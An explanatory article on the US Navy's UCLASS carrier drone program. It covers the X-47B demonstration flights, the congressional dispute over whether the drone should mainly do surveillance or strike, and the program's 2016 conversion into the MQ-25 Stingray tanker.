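# UCLASS: the US Navy's carrier strike drone that became the MQ-25 tanker

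## The Navy's plan for an unmanned combat aircraft and the X-47B tests

UCLASS, short for Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike, was a US Navy program to put armed drones on aircraft carriers. The Pentagon approved planning for it in 2011 and ended the program in early 2016, before the Navy had chosen a company to build the aircraft. Its replacement, a program for an unmanned tanker to refuel other aircraft in flight, produced Boeing's MQ-25 Stingray. The Navy, the Joint Staff, Congress and outside analysts could not agree on what the UCLASS drone was for. Some wanted an aircraft that could watch a wide area for many hours and carry a few bombs, while others wanted a bomber that could get past modern air defenses and hit targets far inland. Both ideas were older than the program, as was the X-47B, the experimental jet that showed a drone could operate from a carrier.

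### The reach of a carrier's aircraft

A carrier fights mainly with its air wing, the squadrons that fly from its deck. Around 2010 a standard US wing had 44 strike fighters, a few aircraft for jamming enemy radars, a few flying radar stations and some helicopters. Strike fighters can both fight other aircraft and drop bombs. Ehrhard and Work (2008), in *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking*, a book-length case for a carrier drone, put the wing's best striking distance at 200 to 450 nautical miles. With two air-to-air missiles and four 1,000-pound bombs, the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet could fly out about 500 nautical miles and return without refueling.

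Refueling in the air extends that distance, but it depends on tankers being available. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 200 land-based tankers flew from 15 bases to support the air campaign, and crews still gave up many strike missions because they could not get fuel in time. Super Hornets also flew more than 400 sorties as tankers and could not be used for strikes on those flights. Ehrhard and Work also treated about ten hours as the longest mission that fighter crews can fly regularly, however much fuel they get.

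None of this mattered much while carriers faced little threat of attack, as in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. But China was buying submarines, strike aircraft and reconnaissance systems to find and sink ships far out at sea, and working on ballistic missiles meant to hit carriers. The Pentagon uses the term anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, for defenses that keep an opponent's ships and aircraft at a distance. A carrier that has to stay outside the range of these defenses may be too far away for its own fighters to reach the enemy.

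Ehrhard and Work proposed an unmanned jet that could strike at 1,500 nautical miles or more without refueling, about three times as far as the Super Hornet. With tankers, it could stay airborne for 50 to 100 hours because its operators could work in shifts. In their example, a carrier leaving Pearl Harbor launches several of these drones at once. After two refuelings and about ten hours, they reach the Taiwan Strait, 4,440 nautical miles away, with enough fuel to stay for six more hours. These were advocates' projections for an aircraft that nobody had yet flown, and the most striking ones depended on tankers along the route.

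To survive over the Strait, such a drone would also need stealth, meaning shaping and materials that make an aircraft hard for radar and other sensors to detect. Cockpits and upright surfaces such as tail fins make an aircraft easier to detect, and designers can leave both off a drone. A tailless aircraft tends to come in to land with its nose high, which would make it hard for an onboard pilot to see the deck but isn't a problem for a drone.

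### The programs before UCLASS

The Navy had been working toward such an aircraft, with interruptions, since 1999, when it began research on a naval unmanned combat air vehicle (N-UCAV) with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk technology. Despite its name, the aircraft was to be a scout that would fly into protected airspace and find targets for the crewed aircraft behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015). The Navy meant to keep crewed jets for attacking air defenses and jamming radars. The Air Force had its own project with DARPA and wanted its drone to do the dangerous job of attacking missile and radar sites, which the Navy was reserving for pilots.

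At the end of 2002, the Office of the Secretary of Defense told the Navy and Air Force to merge their efforts. The resulting Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program, or J-UCAS, was much more ambitious. Its drones were to strike, jam, attack air defenses and gather intelligence deep inside defended territory. Boeing's two X-45A test aircraft, begun under the Air Force project, made some progress toward this. One of them hit a ground target with an inert 250-pound guided weapon in April 2004. Ehrhard and Work report that in a February 2005 test, the two aircraft responded to an unplanned target after computing which one had the right weapon, position and fuel to attack it.

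The 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's four-yearly look at its strategy and forces, called for an end to J-UCAS and gave the Air Force and Navy separate projects. *Navy Strategy for Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System Defers Key Oversight Mechanisms* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, dates the cancellation to late 2005, before the review's report came out in February 2006. The Air Force was to develop a new bomber, and the Navy was to "develop an unmanned longer-range carrier-based aircraft capable of being air-refueled." The Navy named its project the Navy Unmanned Combat Air System, or N-UCAS, and wanted it to deliver much of what J-UCAS had promised.

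Before buying such an aircraft, the Navy wanted proof that one could work on a carrier. It started the Unmanned Combat Air System Demonstration (UCAS-D) and in August 2007 gave Northrop Grumman the contract to build and test two X-47Bs. Congress had given the Navy only $100 million of the $239 million it requested for fiscal year 2007, which delayed the planned carrier tests from 2011 to 2013. The demonstration was limited to launching, landing, moving around the deck and flying in the airspace near the ship. Ehrhard and Work complained that the Navy had dropped the aerial refueling test planned under J-UCAS, and that it had no plan to test strikes by several drones together or by drones alongside crewed jets.

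The Congressional Research Service compared what each program required. Its findings up to 2011 were these:

| Program | Missions | Airspace |
|---|---|---|
| N-UCAV, 1999 | Surveillance and reconnaissance | Protected |
| J-UCAS, 2003 | Surveillance and reconnaissance, precision strike, attacks on air defenses, electronic attack | Deep, denied enemy territory |
| N-UCAS, 2006 | Surveillance and reconnaissance, precision strike, attacks on air defenses | High-threat areas |
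| UCLASS, 2011 | Surveillance and reconnaissance, precision strike; possibly attacks on air defenses and electronic attack | Highly contested |

"Possibly" marks missions for which the Research Service could not find a definitive public source. It judged that the requirements became less demanding overall. That is fair from 2003 onward, but the list of missions was short at first, grew under J-UCAS and then shrank. Surveillance is the only mission in all four rows, so it was part of the plan from the start and not a later substitute for the bomber. The aircraft was also always meant to fly where an enemy could shoot at it, even as a scout in 1999.

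### What the X-47B did

The X-47B was a tailless flying wing about 38 feet long and 62 feet across. With its wings folded, it took up slightly less deck space than an older F/A-18C fighter. Its design allowed for 4,500 pounds of weapons, though the Navy did not intend to arm the two demonstrators. According to Defense Industry Daily's *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray*, it had the shape of a stealth aircraft but not the stealth coatings, and sensors were not a main focus of the program. The first demonstrator flew in California in February 2011.

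On May 14, 2013, the Navy launched an X-47B from the carrier USS George H.W. Bush off Virginia. Photographs from that month on CBS News show a Northrop Grumman employee driving the aircraft on deck with a controller worn on the arm. Sailors attached it to the catapult for launch. The jet weighed 41,000 pounds and left the deck at 171 knots, according to AINonline's *X-47B Completes First Catapult Launch Carrier Deck* (2013). It made low approaches to the ship, then crossed the Chesapeake Bay and landed at Naval Air Station Patuxent River, Maryland, 65 minutes after takeoff. During the flight, an operator aboard the carrier passed control to another ashore, according to the Naval Air Systems Command's *A 'watershed event'* (2013).

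Accounts of that day differ on who was flying the aircraft. AINonline reported that operators controlled it at takeoff and landing, while Defense Media Network described an autonomous takeoff followed by commands from the ship. The difference is mostly about what counts as "control", since operators told the aircraft what to do next and its software flew it.

The X-47B made its first arrested landing at sea on July 10. Its hook caught a cable stretched across the deck, which stopped the aircraft from about 145 knots in less than 350 feet, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *X-47B Makes Historic First Arrested Landing at Sea* (2013). Because the ship was moving, the aircraft needed the ship's position as exactly as its own. Both carried a precise form of GPS and exchanged their positions over a data link in real time, as program officials explained in Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted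 Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013). The Navy catapulted the jet off again and landed it a second time within the hour. Northrop Grumman's program manager said both landings were within inches of the planned spots.

On the third approach, four miles from the deck, one of the aircraft's three redundant computers failed. The computers constantly checked one another, and when the other two detected the fault, the aircraft pulled up without waiting for an order. A human operator then took over deciding where it should go, and the test team sent it to an airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia, where it landed safely. Five days later the Navy sent the second X-47B to the ship, but it returned to Patuxent River because of a problem with its test instruments. Ewing's *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts* (2013) counts two landings in four attempts.

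NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* lists sixteen precision approaches to the carrier, including five planned wave-offs (deliberately abandoned landings), nine touch-and-goes, in which the wheels touch the deck and the aircraft flies on, and two arrested landings. Those three figures add up to sixteen, so the failed third approach of July 10 does not seem to be among them. The carrier flights followed more than 160 approaches and six arrested landings ashore, along with thousands of simulated ones. Budget cuts and the carrier's other duties had left so little time at sea that the program manager spoke of counting it in minutes. Four landing attempts are too few to judge reliability, but the two successes showed that an unmanned aircraft can land on a carrier, and the automatic wave-off was also a useful result. In August 2014 the Navy flew an X-47B together with crewed F/A-18s from another carrier,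 the USS Theodore Roosevelt, launching and landing the two types 90 seconds apart.

Ehrhard and Work had criticized the program for omitting a test of aerial refueling. The test was later restored and became the program's last objective. On April 15, 2015, the X-47B made its first contact with the drogue, a basket trailing on a hose behind a K-707 tanker. The full transfer followed on April 22. According to AINonline's *X-47B Accomplishes First Unmanned Aerial Refueling Mission* (2015), the drone exchanged messages with equipment on the tanker, steered its fixed probe into the basket, took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel and disconnected.

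These are all difficult flight-control problems, but in each of them the other party cooperates and success is defined in advance. The carrier transmits its position, and the tanker holds out a basket. Choosing a target is different because an enemy hides, moves and sets out decoys, the sensors have to tell a missile launcher from a truck, and a person has to answer for the decision to fire. The X-47B program, UCAS-D, did not test any of this. The X-45As had come closer in 2005, eight years before a drone landed on a carrier, but UCAS-D did not continue that work. An X-47B landing is therefore good evidence that a carrier can operate a large unmanned jet, but very little evidence of whether the jet could fight by itself.

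### What the demonstration cost

The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on UCAS-D, according to the Congressional Research Service, and GAO gave the same figure in 2013. Much smaller published figures cover only Northrop Grumman's contract for the two demonstrators and their tests. That contract was worth $636 million when the Navy signed it in 2007, and Nextgov reported an estimated value of more than $800 million in July 2013. Neither contract figure includes the Navy's own engineers and test staff, the changes needed to fit the system to the ships, or the work of other companies.

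The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) gives the fullest breakdown, with a total of $1,475.5 million. Of this, the Navy's aircraft test center received about $116 million for integrating aircraft and ship and another $72 million for systems engineering. The total is higher than GAO's because the Navy added about $61 million in fiscal years 2014 and 2015 for more time at sea and the refueling work.

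### The 2011 requirement

In 2011, when the first X-47B had only just begun flying and had not yet been tested on a carrier, the Navy took the follow-on program, UCLASS, to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), the senior officers from all the services who approve what a major new weapon must be able to do. The council endorsed the program's Initial Capabilities Document, the basic statement of what a system is for, in April and formally approved it on June 9, according to later Navy budget papers.

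The document called for a "persistent, survivable carrier-based" aircraft for precision strike and for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means watching an area and finding targets in it. "Persistent" means able to stay over one place for a long time, and "survivable" means able to do so where someone is trying to shoot the aircraft down. The Congressional Research Service accordingly lists the 2011 aircraft as intended for highly contested airspace. The phrase did not specify how many hours the aircraft had to stay up, how many bombs it had to carry or which air defenses it had to survive. The requirement stood for eighteen months, until the council rewrote it in December 2012.

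## Surveillance aircraft or stealth bomber: the dispute of 2012 to 2015

The council rewrote the requirement mainly to save money. Its memorandum of December 19, 2012 made affordability the first priority for UCLASS and described an aircraft that would operate mostly in permissive airspace, where an enemy cannot shoot it down, or against weak defenses. The drone would support other forces where defenses were strong. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare, attributed the loss of striking power to tight budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

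The Research Service dates a related memorandum to the same day. But the Joint Staff dates it to June 8, 2012, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment* (2015), the record of a July 2014 hearing. The Joint Staff manages the council's work, so its date is probably right. If so, some months before the council set the new numbers, it was already asking for an affordable aircraft within three to six years.

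GAO's 2013 report gives the same reason for the change. The council found the Navy's earlier requirements unaffordable and told the Navy to reduce them. Even after the cuts, the Navy estimated it would need $3.7 billion to $5.9 billion to develop the system and field the first 6 to 24 aircraft, but it expected to budget only $3.2 billion through fiscal year 2020.

In April 2013 the Chief of Naval Operations approved a draft of the detailed requirement, which included a price limit. Together, the aircraft needed for one orbit 600 nautical miles from the carrier could cost no more than $150 million to build. An orbit is continuous coverage of one area by aircraft that relieve each other. The Navy could pay $50 million per aircraft for a design that needed three per orbit but only $25 million for one that needed six, so the limit favored aircraft that could stay up for a long time. Ronald O'Rourke,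 the Research Service's naval specialist, told the House that the limit was also somewhat circular, because the Navy had based it on the likely cost of the program as already defined.

In August 2013 the Navy gave Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman $15 million each for preliminary designs. It sent them a draft request for proposals on April 17, 2014, according to AINonline's *U.S. Navy Releases Draft RFP for UClass Vehicle* (2014). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Issues Classified Draft Request for Stealth RPA* reported that the draft was classified and that the Navy planned to spend about $2.67 billion on the program over five years.

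### The Navy's aircraft

On July 16, 2014, the House subcommittee responsible for naval forces questioned both sides. Its chairman, Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican, already thought the Navy was asking for the wrong aircraft. Vice Admiral Paul Grosklags, who worked on Navy acquisition, and Mark Andress, who oversaw the UCLASS requirements, defended the program. Brigadier General Joseph Guastella spoke for the Joint Staff.

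Under the threshold requirements, the minimum for the first aircraft, UCLASS had to fly for 14 hours without refueling and carry at least 1,000 pounds of weapons internally. Two external attachment points would each hold another 3,000 pounds of weapons, fuel or sensors. The system had to maintain two orbits 600 nautical miles from the carrier or one at 1,200, and each aircraft had to be able to strike a target 2,000 nautical miles away and return. The objective requirements, which the Navy meant to meet later, included 2,000 pounds of internal weapons and better survival against air defenses.

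Grosklags said the most important gap UCLASS would fill was in long-lasting surveillance and targeting from the sea, with some ability to strike. As evidence, he cited a joint request from the US commands for Africa, the Middle East and special operations. But the Joint Staff's chronology records that in June 2012 the council did not validate a proposed urgent request for sea-based surveillance. If that was the same request, commanders in the field wanted such an aircraft, but the council had not accepted their case for getting one urgently.

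Guastella argued that no single aircraft had to do everything. The council compared UCLASS with all the services' surveillance and strike systems, including satellites, and could assign very distant targets to another system. Forbes replied that the same reasoning applied to surveillance, which many other systems already provided.

### The critics' aircraft

Three outside witnesses wanted a different drone. Robert Martinage, a former deputy under secretary of the Navy, worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank. Shawn Brimley had worked in the Pentagon and the White House before joining the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Bryan McGrath, a consultant, had helped lead the Navy policy team for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign.

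Like Ehrhard and Work, Martinage wanted a drone that could find and hit well-defended targets even if Chinese missiles kept its carrier 1,000 miles or more from the coast. He proposed an aircraft that could fly for 8 to 10 hours without refueling, giving it a combat radius of 1,700 to 2,000 nautical miles, or for 24 to 48 hours with refueling in flight. It would carry 3,000 to 4,000 pounds of weapons internally, about as much as the crewed F-35C fighter, and be stealthy from all directions against many kinds of radar.

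Martinage had not seen the latest classified request, although he had reviewed earlier drafts while in the Navy Department. Brimley had seen no draft and relied on public statements and press reports. The critics' main numbers were still accurate, and the Navy's witnesses confirmed both the 14 hours and the 1,000 pounds.

### How endurance trades against payload and stealth

Martinage described the design problem as a triangle of endurance, payload and stealth, within a size limit set by the carrier's deck. More fuel leaves less room for weapons. A stealthy aircraft hides its engine behind a curved intake and shapes the exhaust to reduce heat, but this restricts airflow, so the engine burns more fuel and the aircraft can't fly as long. O'Rourke preferred a square, with cost as the fourth corner, because a fixed budget also limits what designers can achieve with the other three.

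The extra hours would reduce the number of sorties (individual flights) needed to watch an area for a full day. Suppose the drone flies at 450 knots and keeps no fuel in reserve. A trip to an area 600 nautical miles away and back takes about 2.7 hours, and the drone can spend the rest of its endurance on station, watching the area. Dividing 24 by the hours on station gives the average number of sorties needed per day.

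| Distance from carrier | Endurance | Hours on station | Sorties per day | Total flight hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 nautical miles | 14 hours | 11.3 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 600 nautical miles | 10 hours | 7.3 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 600 nautical miles | 8 hours | 5.3 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 14 hours | 9.6 | 2.5 | 35 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 10 hours | 5.6 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 8 hours | 3.6 | 6.8 | 54 |

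The 8-hour aircraft needs about twice as many sorties at 600 miles and 2.7 times as many at 1,000. Any fuel reserve would widen the gap, because it would take up a larger share of the 8-hour aircraft's time on station. The difference matters much less for a single strike, because at this speed an 8-hour aircraft could spend more than three hours looking for a target 1,000 miles away before hitting it.

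Endurance also matters because carriers do not normally launch and land aircraft around the clock. Martinage described a standard flying day of 12 hours, and Guastella said that a 14-hour drone could provide 24-hour coverage within a standard day. But if a drone flying at 450 knots launched just before the deck closed and its station was 600 miles away, it would have to head home about 40 minutes before a replacement could arrive the next day. At 1,000 miles, the gap would be nearly two and a half hours.

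Martinage proposed adding three or four hours to the flying day for the shorter-endurance aircraft, or allowing one or two landings overnight. The longer day would help near the ship, but at 600 miles an 8-hour drone would still leave a gap in surveillance of about three hours. Closing that gap would require a tanker or more launches during the night, so the Navy had good reason to want long endurance if it wanted constant surveillance far from the ship.

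### Whether 14 hours ruled out stealth and payload

According to Martinage, an aircraft small enough for a carrier could fly for 14 hours with existing engines only if its designers gave up some stealth and room for weapons. Grosklags, who had the companies' preliminary designs, disagreed. In answers after the hearing, he wrote that he expected proposals that combined 14 hours with "a high degree of low observability". But the required level of stealth was classified, and his "high degree" may have been well short of what Martinage wanted.

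Payload is easier to judge. Andress told Forbes that the aircraft could carry much more than 1,000 pounds and still stay up for 14 hours. Grosklags then clarified that the 14-hour requirement applied to an aircraft carrying a single laser-guided bomb. Companies could offer a larger payload, but the Navy would not require the aircraft to stay up for 14 hours while carrying it. Commanders could then choose between endurance and weapons for each mission.

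Grosklags later wrote that a 14-hour aircraft would carry 1,000 to 2,000 pounds of weapons internally, between a quarter and two-thirds of what Martinage proposed. It could carry far more on external attachment points, but weapons hung there make an aircraft easier for radar to detect. The critics were therefore right that the Navy's drone would carry fewer weapons on a mission that required stealth.

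Whether the aircraft would carry enough weapons depended on the target. Guastella said it could hold two to four 500-pound bombs internally, or four to eight smaller bombs that can glide to a target from a distance. He considered this enough for the targets in the Navy's study. Martinage argued that four small bombs could never overwhelm the defenses of a modern Chinese destroyer. The Navy's most demanding scenario involved a group of enemy warships, but Andress would discuss the details only in a classified meeting.

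Grosklags also attacked the alternative, saying that an 8- to 10-hour aircraft that carried 4,000 pounds and "could not be seen by anybody" was "not technically achievable today". This exaggerated the proposal, since Martinage had asked for enough stealth to find and hit targets without being shot down. In CSBA's *Navy Program at Center of Drone Survivability Debate*, Martinage replied that designers could enlarge the shape of the X-47B and quickly reach 8 hours of endurance and a payload of 3,000 to 4,000 pounds. The X-47B had shown that this shape could work on a carrier, but it had flown without weapons or stealth coatings. The larger aircraft may have been possible, but enlarging the design, adding weapons and coatings, and fitting the result on a crowded deck would have required a new development program, which was unlikely to be quick.

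### Whether Triton and Fire Scout already met the need

The critics also doubted that the Navy needed another surveillance drone. The Navy planned to buy 68 MQ-4C Tritons, large land-based drones that can fly for more than 30 hours. Martinage estimated that three Tritons, including a spare, could watch the sea around a carrier group continuously. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter with an endurance of about 12 hours, could fly from destroyers and other ships as well as carriers. A 2014 commentary from the Hudson Institute also cited the P-8 patrol plane and the E-2D, the carrier's radar plane.

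Grosklags answered that the Navy had considered Triton and Fire Scout in its analysis of alternatives, the official study that compares possible solutions before a program starts. The Navy rejected both because neither could support a carrier in real time wherever the ship was. Triton needs an airfield ashore, and a carrier group's commander has to ask someone else for its use. McGrath agreed that commanders prefer aircraft they control, but pointed out that they already depend on others for satellite data and much of their in-flight refueling. He did not think control alone justified the deck space.

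The two sides disagreed partly because they had different jobs in mind for the aircraft. The critics had a strong case on watching the sea around the carrier, and the Navy's witnesses did not show why three Tritons could not do that. But the requirement also called for armed orbits up to 1,200 nautical miles away, in regions where the United States might have no airfield. Martinage acknowledged that some officials wanted UCLASS as insurance against losing bases for armed drones such as the Reaper. He replied that the feared losses had not happened, which weakened the case for insurance but did not eliminate it.

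### Whether the 8-hour design cost four times as much

The analysis of alternatives covered designs with 8 to 24 hours of endurance. Andress said that a 24-hour aircraft would be the cheapest way to provide coverage but would be too hard to operate from a carrier, mostly because of its wingspan. He put the life-cycle cost (development, production and years of operation) of the 8-hour design at more than four times that of the 14-hour design.

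If the figure was sound, this was the Navy's strongest argument, because its own study had found little difference in performance. O'Rourke reported after the hearing that, according to the Navy, the 8-hour design was about as effective in three of the four tactical situations examined and somewhat less effective in the fourth. Guastella also wrote that an 8- to 10-hour aircraft might have the same surveillance and strike capabilities but would need costly refueling to fit the carrier's schedule.

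Most of the fourfold difference probably came from buying and operating the aircraft, since Andress told the subcommittee that going from 8 to 14 hours added negligible technical or cost risk in development. He mentioned fuel, the burden on tankers and the work of adapting tankers to an unmanned aircraft. Extra flying alone does not produce a factor of four. In the 450-knot example, the 8-hour design flies about 20 percent more hours per day than the 14-hour design at 600 miles and 54 percent more at 1,000. Even at 1,200 miles, the farthest orbit in the requirement, it needs 9 sorties against 2.8, a little over three times as many.

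A slower aircraft would change the result. At 300 knots, an 8-hour drone would use all its endurance flying 1,200 miles and back, leaving no time there unless a tanker refueled it. The Navy's witnesses did not say what speed they had assumed or break down the costs. The ratio may be correct for the design and missions they studied, but it does not show that Martinage's faster aircraft would cost four times as much.

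Martinage thought the bomber need not cost much more to build, because stealth comes mainly from shape and an aircraft's price roughly follows its weight, but he gave no estimate. Brimley also had no cost figures, but said he would accept a price 20 to 35 percent higher for an aircraft that could strike defended targets. Both assumed that tankers would be available in wartime, which keeps much of the expense out of the drone's price. O'Rourke wanted Congress to consider how each design would affect the carrier's limited supply of tankers.

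The result also depended on which scenarios the Navy had chosen. After briefings from the four companies, O'Rourke thought some in the industry might accept the findings, while others might argue that the Navy had picked the wrong scenarios. He suggested looking at whole campaigns against an enemy force, where long-range strike might matter more than it did in four separate scenarios.

### Whether the Navy could upgrade it later

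The Navy planned to start with light strikes in permissive airspace and improve the aircraft over time. Andress acknowledged that the request for proposals was not designed to meet the objective requirements. The first aircraft would have provisions for aerial refueling, for instance, but the Navy did not expect refueling to work by the first deployment in 2020. Later roles included giving fuel to other aircraft.

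Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether other weapons had developed in this way. O'Rourke cited the F/A-18 fighter and the E-2, both of which the Navy had improved through several versions. The F/A-18 is an awkward precedent for the Navy's argument, because its biggest change, the Super Hornet, was a larger aircraft rather than an upgrade to existing ones.

Martinage accepted that the Navy could add coatings, sensors and weapons later, but not that it could change the aircraft's shape or the path of air through its engine without building a new aircraft. He expected the 14-hour requirement to lead to the wrong choices for both. Grosklags agreed that these features had to be right from the start, but said that the companies' designs took account of them and could become stealthier without major changes to the airframe. They therefore disagreed about whether particular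 designs could be improved enough later, and only Grosklags had seen those designs. His access gives his answer some weight, but he was also defending his own program, and the public could not check what he said.

### The delay

At the time of the hearing, the Pentagon expected to approve the final request for proposals within about a week, but it did not. By October, disagreements inside the Defense Department had delayed the request several times, according to CNAS's *To Save the Navy's Next-Gen Drone, Kill It First* (2014), which called for new requirements written from scratch. The House had passed a provision to withhold money until the Secretary of Defense certified the requirements. On July 31, the National Defense Panel, a group appointed by Congress, had called for longer-range strike aircraft on carriers, "manned or unmanned (but preferably stealthy)". That supported the critics'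 view of the threat, although a crewed aircraft would also have met the panel's recommendation.

The Pentagon then decided to review all its airborne surveillance programs and the future mix of aircraft on carriers. In February 2015 the Navy cut its planned UCLASS budget for fiscal year 2016 from $668.7 million to $134.7 million and moved the aircraft contract to early 2017.

GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System*, published in May 2015, attributed UCLASS's delay to the unresolved question of whether it should be mainly a surveillance or a strike aircraft. The contract had slipped from fiscal year 2014 to 2017, and the first operational aircraft from 2020 to 2022 or 2023. GAO warned that a strike aircraft could be more demanding and expensive, and that the Navy would probably have to reconsider its designs, technology and funding if it chose one. The four companies had designed their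 aircraft for the surveillance requirement, so choosing a strike aircraft might have left the Navy with little use for the work it had paid them to do.

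## The 2016 tanker decision and the MQ-25 since

In February 2016, after a review of surveillance aircraft, the Defense Department replaced UCLASS with the Carrier-Based Aerial-Refueling System (CBARS), an unmanned tanker that would also do some surveillance. It announced the change along with its budget for fiscal year 2017. Neither side in the argument over UCLASS got the drone it wanted. Refueling, which the Navy had already listed as a later role for UCLASS, became the main job, and most of the strike mission was dropped.

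### Why the Pentagon chose a tanker

A senior defense official explained the decision in Breaking Defense's *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget*. Carriers were short of strike fighters, and Super Hornets were doing most of the air wing's refueling. An unmanned tanker would free the Super Hornets for combat. The official said the Pentagon would have liked an unmanned bomber too, but "we don't have enough money."

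The official did not say what share of Super Hornet flights went to refueling, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The Super Hornets' tanker flights over Iraq in 2003 show that the burden was real, but they are evidence from only one campaign. The Navy has since also argued that the tanker would reduce strain on the fighters it uses for refueling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026).

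Money was short partly because the same budget plan sped up purchases of the F-35C, the Navy's stealthy crewed fighter. The plan also included two Super Hornets in 2017, to replace combat losses, and 14 more in 2018. The official argued that carriers needed more stealth aircraft by the early 2020s. The F-35C was already in production, while a stealthy drone was still being designed. That was a good reason to buy F-35Cs first, but it did not settle whether a stealthy drone should follow. The official said the Pentagon needed more time to decide.

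Breaking Defense first reported that the tanker would be unarmed. It corrected the article after the Navy said at its budget briefing on February 9 that the drone would have "limited strike" capability. Vice Admiral Joseph Mulloy, who was responsible for matching the Navy's plans to its budget, told USNI News the order of work would be "more refueling, a little bit of ISR, weapons later". Mulloy called the new requirement an 80 percent solution for the initial UCLASS design. The Navy would probably drop some of the most demanding specifications and try to make the aircraft more survivable later.

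### What the Navy planned to spend

GAO reported in March 2016 that the Navy planned to spend $89 million on CBARS in fiscal year 2017, followed by $349 million, $544 million, $646 million and $532 million in the next four years. That comes to $2.16 billion. The Navy had previously planned to invest more than $3 billion in UCLASS through fiscal year 2022. The two totals cover different periods, so the difference between them does not show how much the Navy saved.

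The small sum for 2017 would not necessarily slow the start of work, because Congress had already provided $434 million for unmanned carrier aviation in its spending bill for fiscal year 2016. This was about $300 million more than the Navy had requested for UCLASS, and it came when leading members of Congress were pressing for a strike aircraft. Mulloy said that CBARS could draw on this money, and that the Navy would use it to have the UCLASS competitors scale down their designs.

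Congress did not block the change and has since funded the tanker almost in full. For fiscal year 2026, it provided $1.03 billion, $10 million less than the Navy requested, and a separate law added $100 million to speed up production.

The Navy also wanted a simpler program. Grosklags, who had defended UCLASS before the House in 2014, now headed the Naval Air Systems Command. He said his staff had cut the specification from thousands of mandatory statements to a couple of hundred, and that dozens of people would run the program instead of the usual hundreds. The Navy planned to choose a company early in fiscal year 2018 and have the tanker in service by the mid-2020s.

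### Whether a tanker was an answer to air defenses

CBARS would not be stealthy and would stay out of the defended airspace where critics of UCLASS wanted a drone to strike. When Breaking Defense raised this objection, the official replied that the Air Force's new stealth bomber was a key part of the answer. The tanker would extend the range of the carrier's crewed fighters, including the F-35C.

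This reply is partly convincing. A tanker helps every fighter in the wing that can refuel in flight, and it does not need the sensors and weapons that would have made a bomber expensive. But it does not increase how long a crew can fly, and pilots must still fly the most dangerous part of the mission.

The plan to make the tanker more survivable later was less convincing, since Grosklags and Martinage had agreed in 2014 that the basic design has to allow for stealth from the start, and the Navy was now choosing an aircraft without that requirement. The Navy could learn from CBARS how to operate drones from a carrier, but a stealth bomber would still need a new airframe.

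### How much farther a fighter could fly

The tanker became the MQ-25 Stingray. The Pentagon normally sets at least six primary requirements for a major program, but Congress had let it try a shorter list. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-25 Stingray Program* (2023), the MQ-25 has only two, neither of them for strike. It must work with the Navy's two classes of carrier and deliver a certain amount of fuel.

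The amount of fuel is blacked out in the public version of the audit. The Congressional Research Service puts it at no less than 14,000 pounds at 500 nautical miles from the carrier, while Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) gives 14,000 to 16,000 pounds. These figures cover only fuel passed to other aircraft, so the tanker must also carry enough for its own flight out and back.

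The lower figure is about as much fuel as a Super Hornet holds. By a rough calculation, it could extend the strike radius of two fighters from 500 to 750 nautical miles. Suppose each Super Hornet burns 14,000 pounds evenly over 1,000 miles, enough to hit a target 500 miles away and return. If the two meet an MQ-25 500 miles from the ship, each has used 7,000 pounds, and the tanker can refill both. Each can then fly another 1,000 miles, going 250 miles farther out and 750 miles back to the carrier.

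| Fighters sharing 14,000 pounds | Fuel for each | Greatest distance from the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| No refueling | None | 500 nautical miles |
| Four | 3,500 pounds | 625 nautical miles |
| Two | 7,000 pounds | 750 nautical miles |
| One, refueled on the way out and again on the way back | 14,000 pounds | 1,000 nautical miles |

These distances are optimistic because they leave no fuel for combat or delays. A fighter with external fuel tanks would also burn more per mile, so the same amount of fuel would add less range. However, long-range missiles could hit targets beyond the point where the fighter turns back.

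Even so, the tanker could help a few fighters a lot and a larger group modestly, but it would not match what the critics had asked for. With the carrier 1,000 nautical miles from the coast, each Super Hornet would need an entire MQ-25 load just to reach the shore and return. Martinage had wanted a drone that could make that trip without refueling.

### From Boeing's selection to the first flight

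The Navy chose Boeing in 2018 and gave it a fixed-price contract to develop the aircraft. Lockheed Martin makes the software and much of the hardware for the control station. The MQ-25 is 51 feet long with a 75-foot wingspan, or about 31 feet with the wings folded on deck. It has one turbofan engine and, unlike the X-47B, a conventional body and tail. It passes fuel through the same Cobham hose-and-drogue pod that Super Hornets carry when they serve as tankers.

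Boeing already had a demonstrator, T1, which first flew in 2019. In June 2021 it became the first unmanned aircraft to refuel another aircraft in flight. By the middle of September, Boeing had also announced refueling flights with an E-2D radar plane and an F-35C. The X-47B had taken on fuel in 2015, so the two programs together showed that drones could both receive and deliver fuel in flight.

T1 shares much with the Navy's aircraft, including the engine and landing gear, but lacks some of their features. The Navy originally planned to fly the first of its own MQ-25s in 2021. In 2024 it moved that date to 2025, and the flight took place in April 2026. The estimate for initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit is equipped and trained to use the aircraft, has slipped from 2025 to 2027 and then to 2029.

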